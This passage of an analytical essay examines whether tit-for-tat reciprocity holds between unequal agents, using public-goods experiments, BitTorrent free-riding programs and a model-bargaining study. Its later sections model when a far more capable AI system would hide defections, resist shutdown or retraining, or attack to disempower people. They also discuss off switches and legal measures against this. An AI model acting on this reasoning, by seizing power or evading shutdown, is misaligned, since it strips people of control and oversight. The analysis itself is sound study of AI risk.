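In the misaligned game, no value of δ is high enough to make full cooperation worthwhile for the richer player, who keeps 75 tokens if nobody contributes (P) but gets 72.5 if both contribute everything (R). If the more productive player has the 75 tokens instead, the thresholds for δ are lower than under full equality.

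The games lasted at least 20 rounds, after which the probability of another round (δ) was 0.5. That is high enough for full cooperation to be an equilibrium in the three games where people contributed more than 70% of their tokens, and too low in the two where they contributed less than half. The equilibrium condition predicts which games have higher contributions better than it predicts how much people contribute, since they gave nearly half their tokens even in games where full cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium.

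When productivities differ, the condition is easiest to meet if the more productive player has somewhat more tokens. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the best ratio is about 2.2 to 1, and both players then need a δ of only 0.17. But full cooperation becomes impossible if one player has nearly everything, and the benefit depends on knowing how productive each player is. When the more productive player had more tokens, players did not contribute a significantly larger share than equally endowed players with the same productivities, but they produced a larger surplus because more of the contributed tokens came from the more productive player.

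The experiment also shows that players can match a partner's contribution by share or by amount. Aligned players gave nearly equal shares of their tokens, 73.4% and 73.8%, so the richer one gave about three times as many. In the misaligned game, the richer player gave 39.7% and the poorer one 62.9%. In 12.4% of rounds, both players gave 25 tokens, which was everything the poorer player had but only a third of the richer player's tokens.

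Cooperation can collapse between two reciprocators if one matches the amount the other gives while the other matches the share, even if neither intends to defect. Suppose the poorer player gives all 25 of its tokens and the richer player matches that amount, which is a third of its 75. If the poorer player then matches that share, it gives about 8 tokens. The richer player also gives 8, or 11% of its tokens, and contributions keep shrinking towards zero.

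An agent can match the share its partner gives only if it knows how much the partner has. In *Invisible inequality leads to punishing the poor and rewarding the rich*, Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2019) report that people who cannot see the inequality punish poorer partners and reward richer ones. A program that sees only how much its partner sends has the same problem, because a small contribution may come from a partner that is giving everything it can.

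### Tit-for-tat in BitTorrent

The file-sharing system BitTorrent uses a version of TFT among programs with very unequal resources. People downloading the same file also upload pieces of it to one another. Each participant's program is a peer, and the peers sharing one file form a swarm. In April 2006, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues observed more than 300,000 internet addresses using BitTorrent over 48 hours (*Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, 2007).

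Bram Cohen, who designed BitTorrent, described its upload rule in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (2003). By default, a peer uploads to four others at a time. Every ten seconds, it checks how fast each peer has recently been sending it data and gives its upload slots to the fastest. It temporarily refuses to upload to the rest, which is called choking.

This rule alone would leave out newcomers, who have nothing to send yet, and a peer would never find out whether someone outside its current group was a better partner. Each peer therefore also serves one peer regardless of what it gets back, switching to a different one every 30 seconds. Cohen calls this optimistic unchoking. It serves as TFT's cooperative first move and also gives a peer that has stopped sending another chance, much as GTFT would.

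Under this rule, a peer ranks the other peers by how fast they send to it and divides its upload capacity equally among those it serves, whereas a TFT player returns what it receives. A peer therefore only has to send faster than its competitors to earn a slot, and sending even faster earns it nothing extra from the same partner.

Piatek and colleagues modelled the consequences using the connection speeds they had measured. A peer sending 100 kilobytes per second to each partner could cut its rate to 15 and lower its chance of getting data back by only about one percentage point. A further cut to 10 would reduce that chance by about 40%. Peers with slow connections rarely earned a slot, but they still received more than they sent because others served them optimistically. The researchers compared the system to a progressive tax because a peer's download speed rises less than proportionally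 with its contribution.

### BitTyrant: sending only what is needed

A fast peer in this system loses little by sending less, because most of what it sends doesn't affect what it gets back. Piatek and colleagues built a program called BitTyrant to take advantage of this. For each possible partner, BitTyrant estimates how much it must send to get data back and how much it would receive. It then serves the partners that offer the most data per unit sent until its upload capacity runs out. If a partner keeps reciprocating for three rounds, BitTyrant sends it 10% less, and if a partner fails to reciprocate, BitTyrant raises its offer by 20%.

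The researchers ran BitTyrant and an ordinary program side by side in 114 real swarms, each limited to uploading 128 kilobytes per second. The median speed of BitTyrant relative to the ordinary program was 1.72 times, and in a quarter of the swarms BitTyrant was at least twice as fast. It had little advantage when the file was scarce or it happened to start with poor partners.

In tests with 350 machines, downloads became faster on average when every peer used BitTyrant and still contributed all its capacity. When fast peers instead held back any capacity that no longer improved their own downloads, the average download time for a slow peer rose from 314 to 733 seconds. For a peer with an upload capacity of 100 kilobytes per second, it rose from 108 to 190 seconds.

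### BitThief: sending nothing

*Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (Locher, Moor and colleagues, 2006) describes BitThief, a program that defects completely by uploading no real data. BitThief could still download entire files, and it reached high speeds even in swarms without seeds (peers that already have the whole file and upload it without needing anything in return).

Sirivianos, Park and colleagues tested a similar program in *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit* (2007). The program repeatedly asked for lists of other peers and connected to all of them, instead of the usual 50 or so. These extra connections gave it many more chances of optimistic unchoking and helped it find more seeds. It downloaded faster than an ordinary program in 12 of 15 public swarms, though the researchers tested each swarm only once.

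They also ran private swarms of about 300 peers with equal connection speeds and varied the proportion of free riders. The table gives average download times in seconds.

| Free riders in the swarm | Free riders' time | Contributors' time |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 741 |
| 10% | 823 | 872 |
| 40% | 1,299 | 1,290 |
| 60% | 1,720 | 1,581 |

The upload rule favoured contributors only once free riding had become common. When most peers were free riders, optimistic slots were harder to get, while contributors could still find one another and trade. But by then contributors' downloads took about twice as long as in a swarm without free riders. A user who also wants to save upload capacity might prefer to free ride even when it is slightly slower.

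The free rider collects the first cooperative move from many reciprocators and never plays a second round with most of them. Sirivianos and colleagues also had it disconnect from peers that had stopped serving it and return as a newcomer. This slowed downloads for everyone, apparently because the returning free riders took up optimistic slots that contributors needed to find each other.

BitTorrent's popularity is therefore weak evidence that TFT can discipline unequal partners. Piatek and colleagues concluded that BitTorrent worked well because a few fast peers uploaded much more than they had to and most people used the software unmodified. Two BitTyrant programs that recognise each other match more strictly, trading block for block, which limits how much either can give away. But if every peer did this, the slow peers, who were most of BitTorrent's users, would lose the surplus that made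 their downloads faster.

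## What happens when one agent is far more capable than the other?

BitTyrant did better than ordinary BitTorrent programs because it could estimate how little it needed to send, not because it had a faster connection. Such gaps in capability can matter even when both agents have the same payoffs. One agent may predict its partner's moves better, plan further ahead, hide its defections, or have the power to end the relationship.

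### Defections that go unnoticed

Suppose a weaker agent plays tit-for-tat (TFT) but detects only a fraction d of its partner's defections and mistakes the rest for cooperation. The stronger agent then has the same incentives as it would against generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) with g = 1 − d. It gains by defecting unless δd is at least 2/3, so at δ = 0.9 the weaker agent has to detect at least 74% of defections to deter it.

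If the weaker agent detects only half of the defections, the stronger agent does best by defecting in every second round. The stronger agent can then expect 33.4 points and the weaker agent 18.9. Steady cooperation would give them 30 each.

Missed defections also reduce how often an agent can safely choose to forgive. An agent that detects 80% of defections can safely forgive only about 7% of those it detects.

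### Exploiting a predictable rule

An agent that can predict its partner's rule can work out the best reply to it. In a long game, this doesn't hurt a tit-for-tat player, because the best reply is to cooperate. It can hurt players that use other rules. A constant defector playing Forgiver at δ = 0.9 gains only about one point over steady cooperation, but leaves Forgiver with 4.7 points instead of 30. An opponent that can predict how an agent learns can also extort it.

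Better planning matters less against TFT, since an agent that alone foresees the last round gains just 2 points by defecting in it.

### Replacing the partner

TFT deters defection by threatening to withhold future cooperation, but this threat is weak if the other player can find or build a new partner. Suppose the stronger agent defects once, ends the relationship and then gets w points per round with a new partner. At δ = 0.9, defecting beats continued cooperation if w is above 2.78, so the replacement can be slightly worse than the original partner.

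The stronger party may be a person or a company. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI companies have strong incentives to replace any system whose goals differ from their own. A system whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with an 80% overlap.

The weaker agent also has less reason to cooperate if it expects it might be replaced. If it expects a 30% chance of replacement after each round, its δ falls from 0.9 to 0.63, which is too low for TFT to deter it from defecting.

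### A decisive final defection

A powerful enough agent might be able to defect in a way that ends the game, for example by disabling its partner and taking everything it has. TFT cannot retaliate, because there is no next round. Let q be the chance that such an attack succeeds, V the attacker's total payoff if it does, and F its total payoff if it fails. The stronger agent keeps cooperating only if

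R/(1 − δ) ≥ qV + (1 − q)F.

With R = 3 and δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points. Suppose V is 50, what the agent would get by earning T in every remaining round. The second column of the table shows what an attack is worth if failure leaves the agent with nothing. The last column shows how low F must be to deter the attack.

| Chance of success, q | Value of attacking if F = 0 | F must be no higher than |
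|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | 21.4 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | −50 |
| 0.9 | 45 | −150 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | −1,950 |

If failure leaves the agent with nothing but carries no further penalty, the agent cooperates until q, its chance of success, passes 0.6. Above that, deterring it requires a further penalty, which must grow without limit as q approaches 1 because the agent is less likely to suffer it. When success is certain, the penalty has no effect, and the agent cooperates only if cooperation is worth at least V, the value of success.

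A longer game favors cooperation if the prize for attacking is fixed. At δ = 0.99, cooperation is worth 300 points, so attacking for a prize of 50 never makes sense. But if a successful attacker earns T in every remaining round, the prize V rises to 500 and the threshold for q stays at 0.6.

The inequality also has to hold in later rounds. Suppose an attack by the stronger agent has a 50% chance of success now and a 70% chance from the next round on. Attacking now is worth 25 points, less than the 30 from permanent cooperation, but cooperating once more and then attacking is worth 3 + 0.9 × 35 = 34.5. A weaker agent that foresees this has a reason to attack first, much as players who know which round is last have a reason to defect before it.

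### When unequal models bargain

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much a stronger model gains in ordinary trade. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each gave a Claude agent a $100 budget and a list of belongings to sell. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. The researchers ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

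In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Some gaps were much larger, as when the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike with Opus selling it and $38 with Haiku selling it. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices once the researchers accounted for the seller's asking price.

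The people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance. These participants could compare the outcomes side by side, which customers in a real market can't do.

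This experiment tested only one-off bargaining over single items, so it doesn't show whether a weaker agent could narrow the gap by retaliating in later deals. Most evidence on repeated play between unequal models comes from games like those in *CoopEval*, where both sides can see each defection.

Repetition might help less in bargaining. A trader that mistakes a poor price for a fair one has no reason to retaliate. If it does notice, refusing the deal means giving up its own gain, as refusing extortion does. A record of what similar items sold for would probably help a weaker agent more than a stricter rule for retaliation.

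### Does reciprocity require rough equality?

Thomas Hobbes discussed a version of this problem in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people are equal enough to need a peace agreement because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. In the inequality for a final defection, this means nobody's q is close enough to 1 for them to feel safe.

David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that people would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but would not be bound by justice, and that the creatures could have no property or rights against them, because people would gain nothing from rules that limited their power over such creatures. Resentment here corresponds to retaliation in tit-for-tat, and Hume concludes that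 reciprocity cannot protect anyone who has no way to retaliate.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest. He argued that rational people would become disposed to keep agreements with others who share that disposition, because they would then gain from cooperation that cheats would miss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, in theories of this kind people have reason to accept moral rules because they are vulnerable to one another and can benefit from cooperating. Someone who can neither threaten nor benefit the others gives them neither reason, and so falls outside the agreement.

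Gauthier's theory also requires the parties to be at least "translucent" to one another (Koons 1994), meaning that each has a reasonable chance of telling what kind of decision-maker the other is. If one agent is far more capable, it could check whether the weaker one keeps its agreements while successfully pretending to be trustworthy itself.

Most replies to the claim that the weak fall outside the agreement come from debates about disability. Lawrence Becker argues that many people who seem unable to contribute could do so with suitable support, and proposes mutual insurance for the rest. But people who already know they are healthy have little reason to pay the same premiums as those who need care. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that dependent people contribute by helping to build trust, which makes cooperation easier for everyone. This broadens what counts as a benefit, but it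 doesn't protect dependent people from someone who doesn't need that trust.

Andrew Cohen suggests that a third party can protect those who cannot bargain. For example, Bob might make an agreement with Jane only if she promises not to harm his dog. The dog's protection then depends on what Bob wants and on whether Jane needs his agreement.

Others reject the starting point and hold that people have duties to one another regardless of their power. This moral view may well be right, but it doesn't give a self-interested stronger agent a reason to comply. A weaker agent could rely on it only if the stronger one already cared about such duties.

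### Trade instead of attack

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, apply the problem to people and future AI systems that have goals of their own. They treat people as one player and AI systems as the other. Each side can attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. For people, attacking includes shutting a system down or retraining it. The payoffs are Axelrod's multiplied by a thousand:

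| | AI systems ignore people | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore AI systems | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| People attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

People and AI systems each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Repeated play can't sustain cooperation, because an attack ends the game. The threat of legal penalties doesn't deter AI systems, because they already expect people to shut them down.

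Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down is too fragile a solution. It takes value from people and gives it to AI systems, so AI systems would doubt that people would keep respecting it. It may also be impossible to make such a right generous enough. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to stop AI systems from attacking and keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving them alone, but there wouldn't be enough for both.

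One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI system could then trade a new vaccine for computing power, for instance, and a court could enforce the deal. Without a court, each trade is a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. When a court enforces the contract, a party gets 3 points for keeping it and only 2 for breaking it. After 1,667 trades at 3 points each, each party has earned more than the 5,000 points it could get by attacking.

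This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only for very patient traders. At δ = 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000 points in total, which is less than 5,000. The total exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. That may be less demanding than it sounds, since Salib and Goldstein expect billions of small deals, possibly with very little time between them.

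Their model also assumes, more importantly, that an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 whenever it attacks, so it loses everything it has earned from trade. A real attacker could probably keep much of its wealth, and would compare an attack only with future trade. In the three-round example in their article's appendix, a successful attack is worth 10 points and each trade 4. If attackers kept their earnings, both sides would attack in the last round and, by backward induction, in the first.

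Even on the original assumptions, trade doesn't rule out war, because a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and suggest granting the rights before AI systems become dangerous, as a costly signal that people intend to trade.

### Would a far stronger party need to trade?

Salib and Goldstein concede that cooperation is impossible at the limit of AI power, where an AI system could take whatever it wanted, but they think that limit is a long way off because of comparative advantage. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still does better to pay a slower accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system that is better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its computers if it had more valuable uses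 for its own computing power.

A far more capable AI system could gain by hiring people only if they don't use up whatever it is short of. People can live without advanced chips, so a system short of chips could still benefit from their work. If it were short of energy, which people also need, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to take the energy and let them starve.

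Comparative advantage shows that trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but it doesn't show that trading is better than seizing what they have, which may be the stronger party's alternative. If q is 1, V is 50 and future trade is worth 30, the AI system gains from every trade but would gain more by attacking. Greater capability may make people's labour more useful to the system, as Salib and Goldstein argue, but it probably also lets the system make better use of the resources it could seize.

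Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. One study of Indian cities, for example, links a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims to less conflict today. But neither group there could expect to defeat the other without heavy losses. Hume's example of European colonisers is closer to a case where one agent is far more capable than the other. The colonisers had much to gain from trade with the people they colonised, but often took land and labour by force anyway.

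Weaker agents can also form coalitions. Hume observed that men acting together were strong enough to keep women in subjection, but that women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" and win a share of rights. A coalition can reduce an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker has a 90% chance of defeating each of five opponents and must defeat them all, its overall chance is 59%, just under the threshold of 0.6 in the earlier example. Coalitions can also detect more cheating. If four agents each notice 30% of a partner's hidden defections and share what they see, they notice 76% in total, enough for TFT to deter defection at δ = 0.9.

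Both calculations assume that the members fail independently, but copies of the same model might not. The members must also retaliate together, even though each would do better to leave retaliation to the others. The stronger side can also form coalitions. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves freely, partly because many copies might coordinate easily against people.

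An agent too weak to retaliate can still rely on an outside enforcer, provided the enforcer is stronger than the other party. A court, for example, can make a powerful company pay a customer. Salib and Goldstein don't propose a contract in which each side promises not to attack, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case.

Enforcement can keep an attack from becoming attractive. Once AI systems own property, they have something to lose, so courts can fine them or bar them from trading. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems to improve their own capabilities without human oversight and requiring them to disclose how they use computing power, which would make hidden defections easier to detect. They also discuss an imperfect off switch and a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked.

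If q = 0.8, V = 50 and F = 0 in the inequality, an attack is worth 40 points and cooperation 30. An off switch that stopped half of otherwise successful attacks would reduce q to 0.4 and the value of attacking to 20. Destroying 30% of the prize would reduce V to 35 and the value of attacking to 28. Either measure would make attacking worth less than cooperating. But people would have to put these measures in place while q was still low, because an agent that could already expect to win could stop them.
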